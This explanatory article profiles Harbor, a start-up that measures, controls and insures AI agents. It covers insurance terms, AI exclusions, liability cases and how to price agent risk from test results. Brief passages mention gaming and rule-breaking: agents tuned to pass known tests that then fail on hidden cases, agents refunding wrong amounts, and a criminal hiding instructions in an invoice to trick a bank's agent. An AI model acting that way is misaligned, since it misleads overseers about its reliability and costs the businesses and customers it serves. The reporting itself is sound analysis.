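# Harbor, the start-up that assesses, controls and insures AI agents

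## What is Harbor, and what did it announce in October 2026?

Harbor is a San Francisco start-up that serves companies whose AI systems act on their own. It sells them software that measures and restrains those systems, and insurance for the losses the systems still cause. Harbor operated without publicity until 13 October 2026, when it announced $10 million in seed funding. Three venture capital firms, Base10 Partners, Abstract and 8VC, led the round, according to Bipsiq's *Harbor Raises $10 Million in Seed Funding* (2026), a post on a funding blog.

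Jesús Santos, Daniel Elechiguerra, Cristian Bartolomé and Luis Botín, who met at Stanford University, founded Harbor. The company serves the United States, Europe and Latin America, and its main target customers are banks, insurers and other companies in regulated industries.

Most of what outsiders know about the company comes from two articles published on launch day. Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026) is a short news item that relays Harbor's account of itself. Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, is more useful because it interviewed Santos at greater length and he answered questions that the announcement left open. But a founder is the only source for nearly every fact about how the product works.

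Several other ventures have Harbor in their names. Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator, lists a Harbor that makes software for running clinical trials. The Harbor framework for evaluating AI agents is easy to confuse with this company because of the shared subject. Risk Harbor is a cryptocurrency project. None of them has any known connection with the insurance start-up.

### What an AI agent does

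A chatbot produces text, while an AI agent can also take actions. If a bank's chatbot explains the refund policy incorrectly to a customer, somebody still has to act on that explanation before any money moves. An agent can issue the refund itself. A Fortune article on one of Harbor's competitors (2025) described agents as autonomous systems that can decide and act without constant human supervision.

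Chatbots and agents often run on the same language models but differ in what a developer connects to the model. To build a refund agent, the developer gives the model tools, such as one that looks up an account and another that sends a payment. The model can then produce a request in a fixed format, containing the account and the amount, instead of a reply to the customer. Ordinary software reads the request, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which generates the next step, and this repeats until the task is complete. The damage an agent can do depends on the model, the tools, the data it can read and the permissions its owner has granted. Santos told Exame that a client gives Harbor access to information on all four, along with records of the agent's decisions and actions.

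The institutions that Harbor is trying to win as customers want AI agents to make decisions that involve money. Santos listed credit approvals, increases in credit limits, debt collection, payments, transfers and decisions on insurance claims. An agent may make such decisions thousands of times a day, he said, so an error can recur thousands of times before a person notices. An agent applies the same model and instructions to every case, so a fault in either tends to recur in similar cases, whereas human clerks don't all make the same mistakes.

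More than one company is often involved in an agent. Santos distinguishes between the supplier of the model, the developer that builds the agent, and the deployer that puts it to work. A bank that buys a finished agent from a software firm is only a deployer, while one that builds its own agent on another company's model is also the developer. Harbor pitches to deployers, which in Santos's view tend to carry any risk that contracts haven't transferred to someone else.

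### The insurance terms

Suppose that a bank insures its refund agent. It pays the insurer a premium, which is the price of the policy, usually for a year of cover. The policy has a deductible of $100,000, the part of a loss that the bank bears before the insurer pays anything, and a limit of $5 million, the most that the insurer will pay. Over a weekend the agent sends out 3,000 refunds of $200 each to customers who had no right to them. The bank has lost $600,000. It absorbs the first $100,000 and the insurer pays $500,000. With a loss of $8 million, the insurer would stop at $5 million and the bank would be left with $3 million. In general, for a loss *X*, a deductible *D* and a limit *L*, the insurer pays the smaller of *L* and *X* − *D*, and nothing at all if *X* is below *D*. (Some policies count the deductible as part of the limit, which would lower the maximum payment here to $4.9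 million.)

If the policy instead treats each refund as a separate loss, all 3,000 fall below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. Insurance contracts specify which losses count as a single event. That wording may matter more than the limit for software that can repeat one error all weekend.

Harbor's premiums, deductibles and limits are not public, and the interview with Santos does not give them. Other sellers' stand-alone AI policies have limits of $2 million to $50 million and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, which draws on reporting by The Information.

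Underwriting is deciding whether to insure a risk, on what terms and at what price. An underwriter might refuse to insure an agent that can move unlimited sums, or insure it only if a person approves large payments. The price depends on how often losses occur (frequency) and how much each one costs (severity). Underwriters normally estimate both from past claims. AI agents have little claims history, so Harbor proposes to examine the agent itself instead.

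Capacity is the capital that an insurer commits to paying claims, and the firm whose name a customer sees may have none of its own. A managing general agent, or MGA, prices and underwrites policies on behalf of insurers, which carry the financial risk. ("Agent" here means a business that acts for an insurer, not an AI agent.) Armilla AI, which sells AI insurance with limits of up to $25 million, describes itself as an MGA and a Lloyd's coverholder, meaning that underwriters in the Lloyd's of London market have authorised it to issue policies for them. Another start-up, Klaimee, offers insurance for AI agents with capacity arranged by a separate firm, Algorithmic Insurance Services, according to Coverager's *Klaimee raises $5.5 million*.

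Harbor seems to fit this pattern. Santos told Exame that Harbor does the pricing and underwriting while insurers provide the capacity and take on the financial risk. An MGA divides the work the same way, although Exame does not use the term and Santos did not name the insurers. By contrast, a summary line in Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor as wanting to put "its own money" behind the remaining risk. Santos's version is much more plausible. It comes directly from a founder, and Harbor's $10 million has to pay for staff and software, while a single claim at Armilla's maximum limit would be two and a half times that amount.

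Residual risk is the risk that remains after a company has applied its preventive controls. If a bank would expect 100 wrong refunds a year from an uncontrolled agent, and a check stops 90 of them, the other ten are the residual risk. Those ten are unlikely to be a random sample, because a check is best at catching the errors its designers thought of. The errors that get through will tend to be ones the designers didn't foresee, which are also the hardest for an insurer to price.

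### What Harbor offers

Harbor's software first finds and lists every agent a company runs, then measures each one's operational, security and regulatory risk. Once an agent is at work, a pre-execution check compares each action it decides on with the company's own rules and blocks any that would break them. Insurance is meant to pay for covered losses that occur anyway. The underwriter prices it using the same risk measurement that shows a bank where its agents are weak. When an agent's model, tools or data change, Harbor measures the risk again, and the price of the insurance changes accordingly.

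Other companies had the idea of combining assessment with insurance before Harbor launched. Fortune reported that AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million in seed funding and a plan to combine insurance for agents with audits and certification. Its founding team includes Rune Kvist, an early employee of the AI developer Anthropic, and Rajiv Dattani, a former chief operating officer of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Klaimee, also in San Francisco, raised $5.5 million in seed funding to certify and insure agents. The German reinsurer Munich Re and the start-ups Corgi, Mayflower Specialty and Embroker also sell stand-alone AI cover.

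Harbor emphasizes continuous control. Santos told Insurance Journal that, at the current pace of adoption and development, assessing an agent's risk at one point in time seems useless. This is a fair objection to a certificate that a company earns only once, but a weaker one to a competitor that repeats its tests. It also helps sell software that a client has to keep running and, presumably, keep paying for.

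### How far the business has got

Harbor says it works with banks, insurers and other regulated companies in all three of its regions, but it has not publicly named any of them. "Works with" could refer to paying customers, companies on free trials or companies that helped design the product. Some may have helped with the design, since Harbor says it built its risk framework with "research and enterprise partners".

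Santos told Exame that Harbor is in talks with three of Latin America's five largest banks, whose names are confidential. He did not confirm how many paying customers Harbor has in the region, or how many agents are live there. Talks with banks of that size are a good sign for a company this young, but they are not contracts, and a large bank may well be talking to several suppliers at once.

Santos said that in these conversations the banks were most interested in controlling agents in real time, before an action takes effect. He also said that agents that perform well in tests can struggle to win approval for live use, because someone has to explain to the board, the regulator and the insurer what happens when the agent gets a decision wrong. If he is right about demand, Harbor may sell a good deal of control software before it sells much insurance.

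Santos named one research partner, the Stanford AI Safety Lab, which helped develop the risk framework, but he named no insurer. Neither Exame nor Insurance Journal reports a policy in force or a claim paid. Harbor depends on other companies' capital, so this gap matters more than the missing customer names. A bank considering the cover would want to know who backs it and whether that insurer could pay a large claim.

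Later coverage has added little. *The risk-averse skydiver building insurance for AI agents* (Sellers, 2026), a profile published on 28 October, describes Elechiguerra as a recreational skydiver who calls himself cautious by nature. News reports since then do not appear to mention a named customer, an insurance partner or a senior hire. By early December, less than two months had passed since the launch, which is not long for a company that sells to banks. The three sets of talks in Latin America remain the most specific sign of demand that Harbor has made public.

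## Why might existing insurance not pay for an AI agent's mistake?

Professional liability, cyber and technology errors-and-omissions policies may not pay for an AI agent's mistake, because some insurers are excluding AI. In arguing for a new kind of insurance, Harbor says in Insurance Journal that these policies do pay when an employee makes the mistake. That overstates ordinary coverage, since the policies also leave many employee mistakes unpaid.

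### What the usual policies pay for

General liability insurance pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. It also covers a group of wrongs called personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. Professional liability insurance, or errors and omissions (E&O), pays when a client loses money because of careless professional work. Technology E&O is the version for companies that sell software or other technology. Cyber insurance covers intrusions into computer systems and leaked data, including the company's own costs of investigating and notifying customers.

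E&O policies usually work on a "claims-made" basis, as David Halbreich, a lawyer at Reed Smith, explains in Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026). This means the policy in force when the customer makes the claim applies, and it may exclude mistakes made before a set date. If a bank discovered in 2027 that its agent had been making the same error since 2025, its current policy might cover only the mistakes made from 2026 onward.

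Suppose a business customer tells its bank to pay a supplier $80,000. The bank's AI agent confuses two suppliers with similar names and pays the wrong one, which goes bankrupt before anyone asks for the money back. The right supplier cancels an order, and the customer loses $50,000 in profit. The bank refunds the $80,000, and the customer sues for the lost profit.

The bank's general liability policy pays nothing, because nobody was hurt and standard policies limit property damage to tangible property, which doesn't include money in an account.

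Professional liability insurance gives the bank its best chance of being paid. The bank moves money as a service to clients, and a careless mistake in that service cost this client money. The insurer would probably pay the $50,000 and the legal costs, less the deductible. The $80,000 is harder to recover, because the bank used its own money to correct its own error, and insurers often refuse to reimburse payments that a policyholder made without their consent.

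A bank that doesn't sell technology probably has no technology E&O policy. If a software firm built the agent, that firm may have one, and its insurer would pay whatever the firm legally owes the bank. That amount depends on the firm's contract with the bank.

Cyber insurance probably doesn't pay either, since nobody broke in and no data leaked. A policy may cover cyber incidents but not model failures or hallucinations (false output that a model presents as fact), according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. The bank would have a stronger claim if a criminal had hidden instructions in an invoice to trick the agent.

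In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary James Li sorts other agent failures similarly. An agent that leaks its login credentials causes a cyber loss, and one that sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong person causes an E&O loss. If two agents swap details about their owners' clients, the loss could be either kind.

All four answers would be the same if the bank's agent were replaced by a clerk who misread the supplier's name. It also doesn't matter who made the mistake in the weekend of wrong refunds described earlier, when an agent gave away $600,000 of the bank's own money. None of the four policies would normally pay, because no outsider has a claim against the bank. Crime insurance covers theft by employees, not honest mistakes. This gap in coverage for a company's own losses is much older than AI, but an agent makes it bigger by repeating the error. Santos told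 Exame that Harbor's proposed policy would cover a company's direct losses, which may be a better reason to buy it than the AI exclusions in other policies.

### Silent cover

Most liability policies were written without AI in mind, and many still don't mention it. If a policy covers careless professional work without specifying how the work is done, it arguably covers an AI agent's careless work too, which insurers call silent cover.

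If a policy doesn't mention AI, the policyholder tends to benefit. American courts generally read unclear wording against the insurer that drafted it, and an insurer that relies on an exclusion normally has to prove that it applies.

Insurers dislike silent cover because they are carrying a risk they never priced and can't easily tell how much of it they have. They have also noticed that AI can make familiar losses larger by repeating an error.

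Insurers once had to pay for hacking losses under policies that didn't mention hacking. They responded with exclusions, then with add-ons and separate cyber policies. The law firm Fenwick sees coverage for AI following a similar path.

Rising litigation gives insurers another reason to exclude AI risks. AI-related lawsuits rose by 137% between 2024 and 2025, according to a study by the insurance broker Gallagher cited in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Patent and copyright claims made up about 23% of the cases, so the increase is weak evidence of more lawsuits over agents that send money to the wrong place.

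### What the exclusions remove

The best-known AI exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers and belongs to the data company Verisk. They are endorsements, meaning pages that an insurer attaches to change a policy, and they carry an edition date of January 2026. PropertyCasualty360 (2025), a trade publication, printed the wording:

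- CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from a separate form of cover for products and completed work.

All three define generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create "content or responses", including text and code. An agent built on a language model easily fits this definition. An older credit-scoring model that produces only a number is a harder case, because it is unclear whether a score counts as a response. The phrase "arising out of" is also broad, so an insurer could try to use the exclusion when a person and a model both contributed to the harm.

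Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $110 million from Google for defamation, according to *The coverage gap*, an article in the newsletter aicentral. The company alleges that Google's AI search summaries falsely said the state's attorney general had sued it. A smaller business facing a similar claim would expect its general liability policy to respond, but either of two exclusions, CG 40 47 or CG 40 48, could remove that cover.

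Neither endorsement affects the bank that paid the wrong supplier, because its general liability policy wouldn't have covered the loss anyway. So the exclusions that get the most attention matter least for the financial agents Harbor wants to insure. They are also American forms, and we can learn little from them about policies held by banks in Latin America or Europe.

In 2025, W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, introduced a much more relevant exclusion for E&O, fiduciary liability, and directors and officers (D&O) insurance, which covers a company's leaders when someone sues them over how they ran it. The exclusion removes cover for any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity", according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from Big “I”, a trade association of insurance agents. In the bank's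 professional liability policy, this wording could leave the bank without cover for the customer's $50,000 claim. It also excludes a policyholder's failure to recognise AI content made by someone else, so the bank might have no cover if a clerk paid an invoice that a criminal had forged with AI.

Nobody knows yet how broadly courts will let insurers apply AI exclusions. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer at Lathrop GPM, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that there had been no leading case on them. She expects the first disputes to involve errors and omissions (E&O) and directors and officers (D&O) policies.

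### Are the exclusions becoming the default?

A standard policy has no generative AI exclusion unless the insurer attaches one. Verisk's *2025 Year in Review* lists generative AI among the "exclusionary options" it planned to add to its programmes for small businesses and farms in 2026, and PropertyCasualty360 describes the general liability endorsements as optional. Klaimee, one of Harbor's competitors, thinks ISO is making AI exclusions "the default" for general liability policies, according to the company's profile in Y Combinator's *Klaimee*, but Verisk's own documents don't support this.

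Klaimee has a commercial interest in its claim, because it sells the cover that companies would need if the claim were true. Still, the insurer decides whether to add the endorsement. A customer may find it among its renewal papers, and has to negotiate or change insurer to remove it.

The best evidence on the uptake of generative AI exclusions comes from Insuraviews, a company that tracks insurers' filings with state regulators. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports Insuraviews' analysis of more than 40,000 forms filed between 1 January and 21 April. Seven insurers accounted for over 60% of the generative AI exclusions, and Liberty Mutual and AXA alone for almost 28%. About 40% of these exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay after another policy has reached its limit. Regulators had approved over 41% of the exclusions and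 rejected less than 1%.

These counts of filings can overstate how many policies exclude AI, because an insurer may file an exclusion and keep it in reserve, or attach it only to its riskiest customers' policies, as Big “I” warns. AIG asked for permission to exclude AI claims but told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions, according to aicentral. The counts can also be too low, because surplus lines insurers, which specialise in unusual risks, generally don't need state approval for their wording, and some of them already exclude AI.

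Insuraviews also counted all exclusions, including those unrelated to AI, by type of policy. It found 5,498 for umbrella and excess policies, 2,389 for general liability and 342 for professional liability. This suggests that professional liability, the policy most likely to cover a mistaken payment, has seen fewer new AI exclusions than the others. However, the figures would leave out surplus lines insurers, which sell a good deal of professional liability cover.

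Before the endorsements took effect, George Lewin-Smith, co-founder of the AI insurance start-up Testudo, predicted that 95% of insurers would use them immediately. In July 2026 Joe Lam, the Verisk executive who helped write them, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them, so start-ups probably don't know either.

Some insurers, including Munich Re and Armilla AI, have added cover written for AI. McMullin expects others to charge extra for the risk instead of excluding it, partly because a broad exclusion makes a policy harder to sell. Testudo designed a policy for companies that use generative AI, but initially decided not to insure AI vendors because technology E&O policies already cover them. Klaimee tells customers that E&O won't cover AI agents at all. Testudo's view is more convincing because acting on it meant giving up potential customers.

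Insurers that still cover AI under unchanged policies don't have to file or announce anything, so they are harder to count. Insuraviews expects some future exclusions to exempt AI use that a company discloses and can audit. If that happens, Harbor's records of what an agent did could help a client keep AI coverage under its ordinary insurance, which would leave Harbor with less insurance to sell.

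### Who is liable

An insurer pays a liability claim only if its policyholder is liable, so the bank also needs to know which mistakes it is legally responsible for. AI agents are not legal persons in any jurisdiction, and the law attributes their actions to their owners, as Li explains. In the payment example, the customer would sue the bank, which couldn't defend itself by blaming the agent.

Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that the airline would accept a claim for its bereavement discount after the trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and made the airline pay. The ruling, in a small claims case, doesn't bind other courts, but few judges seem likely to accept the airline's argument.

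A California law, AB 316, prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. Klaimee cites the law as already holding deployers liable, but the person suing still has to prove the rest of the case.

The bank may be able to recover some of its loss from whoever supplied the agent. Santos told Exame that when an outside firm develops an agent, contracts commonly cap the firm's liability at the equivalent of 12 months of the contract and leave the deployer to bear any loss above that, though this depends on the agreement.

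Suppose the bank pays a developer $300,000 a year, and a fault in the agent obliges the bank to pay its customers $2 million. If the contract caps the developer's liability at 12 months of fees, the bank recovers at most $300,000 and must bear the other $1.7 million itself. Even if the developer has a technology E&O policy with a $10 million limit, the insurer pays only what the developer owes. A large bank might negotiate a higher cap, and many contracts lift the cap for certain breaches, such as the misuse of confidential data.

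If the bank builds the agent itself, there is no outside developer to share the loss. The bank may still have a contract with the supplier of the underlying model, but Santos acknowledged that he doesn't know what terms those suppliers negotiate with their largest customers. His view that deployers end up with most of the risk is plausible, but he sells insurance to deployers, and the view is hard to check because most of the relevant contracts are private.

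A cap also binds only the companies that signed the contract. The bank's customers never agreed to it, so they could try to sue the developer directly.

### The Workday case

Job applicants are trying to do that in a closely watched American case on automated decisions. Workday sells software that employers use to sort job applications. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging that its AI tools discriminated against him. He says employers using the tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs, in several cases within hours, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026).

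The court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him try again. On 12 July 2024 it allowed a revised version to go ahead. Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday their traditional function of rejecting candidates or moving them to the interview stage, according to the law firm Proskauer. An employer can't escape liability for discrimination by handing hiring to someone else, and the company it hands the job to can be liable as its agent. (The alleged agent here is Workday, the company, and not its software.)

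In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed people with age discrimination claims to join the case against Workday as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she let most of the newer claims under California law proceed, and in July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling on the age claims. In September the plaintiffs asked her to certify much broader classes, alleging discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability. These classes could include millions of applicants.

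Workday opposed that request on 10 November 2026 and asked the judge to break up the existing age group. It argues that each employer switches on and configures the tools and makes its own decisions. In filings described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that hadn't. The judge has set a hearing for 9 March 2027 and has not yet ruled on either request.

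No court has found that Workday discriminated against anyone. The rulings so far decide only which claims can continue. But they complicate Santos's account, because they show that the supplier of an automated system can face a direct claim from people it has no contract with. If the plaintiffs win, suppliers will carry more of the risk, whereas Workday's defence would shift responsibility back to the employers that deploy the software. Either way, a deployer can't expect to escape liability by buying its software from someone else.

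An employer facing such a claim would turn to its employment practices liability or directors and officers (D&O) insurance, according to *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026), a guide for policyholders by the law firm Jones Day.

### If a company's policies have no AI exclusion

According to Jones Day, the traditional cover in many existing insurance programmes still applies to AI losses. This seems right for a bank whose professional liability policy has no AI exclusion. The customer who lost $50,000 has the same claim whether a clerk or an agent misread the name, and the insurer has no obvious reason to treat the two mistakes differently. The larger gap in cover is for the bank's own money, and that gap would exist without AI.

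An insurer can still use older policy wording to dispute the claim. National Law Review gives the example of an insurer arguing that harm from an AI system was not an accident because the company deployed the system on purpose. That argument seems weak when nobody intended the wrong payment, but the bank might have to go to court to find out.

According to Help Net Security, underwriters now ask in insurance applications how companies supervise their AI, and an insurer may treat the answers as promises and use them to deny a claim. If a bank wrote that a person approves every large payment but then let its agent send one alone, the insurer would have a good defence against the claim.

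If an agent makes the same mistake with thousands of customers, their claims together could also exceed the limit of the bank's professional liability policy, even if the insurer accepts every one. An excess policy could pay the rest, but only if it has no AI exclusion of its own.

For a company whose policies have no AI exclusions, the gap that AI itself creates is fairly small today and consists mostly of disputed claims and losses above the policy limits. It could widen quickly, since these policies usually last a year and an insurer can add an exclusion at renewal. Excess policies need the closest reading, because insurers have filed the largest share of their generative AI exclusions for those policies.

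## How can an agent's risk be measured and priced without past claims?

An insurer can run an agent through thousands of trial cases, count the errors and calculate a price from them. This works reasonably well for small, frequent errors but badly for a rare fault that repeats across many customers, and such a fault could account for most of the insurer's payouts. Harbor's method, as Santos describes it, uses ordinary insurance arithmetic, so its value depends on how good its inputs are.

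### How Harbor says it measures an agent

Harbor starts with its access to the agent's design and to the records of its past decisions. The design limits what can go wrong. An agent with no tool for closing accounts can't close one by mistake, and an agent with a payment limit of $500 can't lose $50,000 in one payment. The records show how often the agent has gone wrong, provided that somebody noticed. A customer complains if the agent wrongly refuses a refund, but usually keeps quiet after receiving one by mistake, so the records will tend to miss the errors that cost the bank money.

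Harbor then turns to a framework of 45 risks. Santos told Exame that for each agent Harbor selects the risks that apply and divides them into possible ways of failing. He did not list them, but for a refund agent, copyright infringement would presumably matter little and incorrect payment a lot. Harbor might divide incorrect payment into sending the wrong amount, paying the wrong account, paying twice, and refunding a customer who lies about having returned the goods.

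Selecting risks based on how a system will be used is a common step, and free software exists for it. *GAF-Guard* (2025) describes one such library, Risk Atlas Nexus, which identifies and ranks AI risks by how a company intends to use a system and recommends tests for them.

For each way an agent can fail, Harbor estimates how often the failure happens, in tests and in live use, and how much it could cost. The agent's permissions, transaction limits, industry and purpose affect these estimates. Harbor then compares the results with a database of its partners' tests and public data, and Santos says this comparison guides the insurance price.

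He did not say how many agents the database covers, or whether it includes any actual losses. Suppose 50 other refund agents averaged one error per thousand test cases and the client's agent made three per ten thousand. The client's agent looks better than average, but nobody can estimate its losses in dollars without a record of what some of the 50 agents' errors cost in use.

Other companies besides Harbor also test agents directly. AIUC sets its prices after trying to break AI systems thousands of times in different ways, according to VentureBeat's *Former Anthropic exec raises $15M to insure AI agents*. Armilla AI says it draws on more than 500 evaluations of AI systems for the certification and risk reports that come with its policies.

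### The Stanford partner and the unpublished framework

Santos named the "Stanford AI Safety Lab" as the research partner, but Stanford University does not appear to have an organization by that name. He may have meant the closest match, the Stanford Center for AI Safety in the School of Engineering, or one professor's research group.

The Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Executive Overview* (2026), a brochure for prospective industry partners, lists Accenture, Torc Robotics, Ford and IBM among its members and sponsors, but not Harbor. Harbor's absence is only weak evidence against a partnership, because the brochure dates from February, when Harbor was still avoiding publicity, and researchers can work with companies that aren't members. Harbor's founders met at Stanford, so they probably have contacts there.

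The centre publicly shares the results of research that members fund through its *Industry Affiliates Program*. Neither Harbor nor the centre appears to have published the 45-risk framework. If the centre helped develop it, the work probably took place outside that programme or is still awaiting publication. Insurance Journal reports that Harbor has mapped the framework to the main official AI frameworks and regulations. That mapping would help a bank's compliance staff, but outsiders can't tell from it what the risks are.

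Other groups publish their lists of risks. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) has a category for agents, which includes unintended consequences of tool use and failures that spread through a network of agents. It also shows which existing standards deal with each category. Publishing Harbor's 45 risks would let a bank's risk staff see whether anything was missing. It wouldn't prove that Harbor's prices are right, because most of the difficulty in pricing is estimating how often losses happen and how much they cost.

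### From an error rate to a premium

Insurers start from the expected loss, which is the average amount they would expect to pay in a year:

*expected loss = frequency × severity*

The premium also has to pay for staff, commissions and the use of the insurer's capital, and leave a profit. If these costs take a fixed share of the premium, then:

*premium = expected loss ÷ (1 − share for expenses and margin)*

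Suppose a bank's refund agent makes 120,000 decisions a year. (All the figures here are hypothetical, since Harbor has published none.) In 20,000 tests the agent makes six errors, a rate of 0.03%. At that rate it would make 36 errors a year, and if the average error costs $1,500, the expected annual loss is $54,000.

The bank then adds controls that stop 80% of the errors before any money moves. About seven errors a year still get through, and the expected loss falls to $10,800. If expenses and margin take 40% of the premium, the other 60% has to cover the expected loss, so the premium is $18,000, compared with $90,000 without the controls.

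This price depends heavily on how well the controls work. If they stopped 60% of errors instead of 80%, the premium would double to $36,000, and six errors are far too few to establish which rate is right.

The average cost can also hide how much the estimate depends on a single expensive error. Suppose five of the six test errors were refunds of the wrong amount, at $300 each, and the sixth was a payment to the wrong account that cost $7,500. The average is still $1,500. Over a year, the wrong amounts would cost $9,000 and the wrong accounts $45,000, so five-sixths of the expected loss depends on one test. The estimate would have been $9,000 if the agent had handled that case correctly, and $99,000 if it had made the same mistake twice. Harbor divides risks into ways of failing, which at least reveals the problem, and it could respond by running many more tests of the expensive failures.

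Severity is fairly easy to estimate for refunds, because a transaction limit caps the loss from each one. It is harder to estimate for some other decisions that banks want to delegate. A bank finds out what a bad credit approval costs only when the borrower stops paying, perhaps years later. A customer who sues for discrimination may claim far more than the transaction was worth.

### When the tests find no errors

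Even if the agent had made no errors in 20,000 tests, its risk might not be zero, because an agent with a low error rate can get through that many tests by luck. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

After 20,000 clean tests, an insurer can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3/20,000, or 0.015%. At that rate, the agent could make up to 18 errors in its 120,000 decisions a year, which would cost $27,000 before controls. To lower that limit to one error a year, Harbor would need 360,000 clean tests, three times as many cases as the agent handles in a year.

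The rule of three also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real cases and that each one adds new information. Suppose the tester writes 200 refund scenarios and runs each 100 times. That makes 20,000 tests, but if the agent's errors depend mainly on the situation, only the 200 scenarios count as separate evidence. The rule then gives 3/200, so as many as 1.5% of live cases could involve a situation that the agent always gets wrong, which would mean 1,800 errors a year. When a seller of AI insurance quotes a large number of tests, a bank should ask how many different situations they covered.

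### One fault repeated across 2,000 refunds

So far the errors have been separate from each other. Now suppose a supplier changes the way its system writes dates, and the agent begins to treat old purchases as recent. Before anyone notices, it pays 2,000 refunds it should have refused. At $1,500 each, the loss is $3 million.

If a fault like this has a 1% chance of happening in any year, it adds $30,000 to the expected loss, nearly three times the $10,800 from separate errors. Assuming that the controls do not catch it either, the total expected loss is $40,800 and the premium should be $68,000 instead of $18,000. The average error rate does not reflect this risk, because the tester ran the 20,000 cases before the date format changed.

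A deductible makes the premium depend even more on the rare fault. Under a policy like the one described earlier, with a $100,000 deductible and a $5 million limit, the bank would pay for every separate error itself. If the policy counted the 2,000 refunds as one event, the insurer would pay $2.9 million for the repeated fault. At the assumed 1% chance of that fault, the insurer's expected loss would be $29,000 a year and the premium about $48,000. If the true chance were 3%, the premium should be $145,000, and an insurer can't determine which figure is right by testing the agent.

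One client's live record doesn't help much either. An agent with a 1% chance of such a fault each year has a 95% chance of going five years without one. An insurer would need to watch hundreds of agents to estimate the rate, but many of them would run on the same few models, so their faults might not be independent.

### How consistently agents repeat a task

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant recent evidence on consistency. The Princeton researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between March 2024 and May 2026. In one set of tasks, the agents handled customer service for a simulated airline, where they could issue refunds and change or cancel bookings. The researchers ran every task five times and, where the model allowed it, switched off the randomness in its word choice.

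Even so, agents often succeeded at a task on one run and failed on another, and consistency was low for every model. The researchers measured consistency by calculating (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded, and averaging the results. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1 on it. An agent that approves the same refund request in three runs out of five scores 0.04.

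The researchers also calculated an overall reliability score that took into account how well agents coped with reworded requests and technical faults, and whether their confidence matched their results. The score improved only slightly over two years of new models. It rose more in customer service than in a second set of tasks, which involved web research and working with files. The newest models broke the airline's rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. But the most common violation for every model was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is a concern for anyone insuring refunds.

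Inconsistency can help an insurer, because an agent that fails at random produces scattered errors, which the expected-loss formula handles well. If an agent fails every time in the same situation, the fault is easier to fix once somebody finds it, but until then it can cause a large repeated loss. An insurer therefore needs to know how an agent's errors are distributed as well as how many there are, and running each test only once won't show the distribution.

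Rabanser and colleagues' measure of safety is close to an insurer's expected loss. It multiplies the chance that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of its violations. They keep it out of the overall reliability score because averaging could hide the catastrophic harm done by an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time.

The study is much too small to supply error rates for pricing. The customer service results come from 26 tasks, or 130 basic runs for each model. Even a perfect score could not rule out an error rate of about 2.3%, or almost 2,800 errors a year for the bank in the example. The study also used only one software set-up for each set of tasks and relied on an AI model to judge rule violations. Newer models may be more consistent, but the results are a good reason not to assume that a more capable model is proportionately safer to insure.

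### How well tests predict performance in use

Even a large test can mislead if it differs from real work. David Rein had active maintainers of coding projects review 296 AI-written code changes, according to *DEMM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for the records that agents leave behind. The maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points lower than the scores from automated tests. Automated tests check whether code works, but a maintainer may also reject working code that is hard to read or maintain. Similarly, a refund agent could pay the right amount and still cause a loss, for example by promising the customer something else in the same conversation.

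*OWE-Bench* (2026) is closer to an insurer's problem, because it compares agents' results on cases they could see with their results on cases they couldn't. The agents worked on engineering tasks such as converting drawings into computer-aided designs and detecting faults in machine bearings. They predicted that they would score 5.5 points lower on the hidden cases, but the actual drop was about three times as large. On the drawing task, Google's Gemini 4 Argon reproduced the sample cases exactly but not similar new ones. The gap was wider where the hidden cases tested something the sample cases didn't, such as an unfamiliar machine.

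These agents were solving engineering problems. The gap may be a different size for agents that handle refunds, but the same cause could easily affect them. If a developer keeps adjusting a refund agent until it passes a known set of tests, its score will improve faster than its performance with real customers. Harbor could reduce this problem by keeping its test cases secret and replacing them often, though Santos did not say whether it does. If the bank's agent made three times as many errors in use as in tests, the correct premium would be $54,000, not $18,000.

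Tests can also make agents look worse than they are. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points out that many tests stop an agent after a set time or number of steps, so some failures are due only to the cut-off. It cites cybersecurity tests in which results kept improving as agents used more tokens (words or parts of words), up to 50 million.

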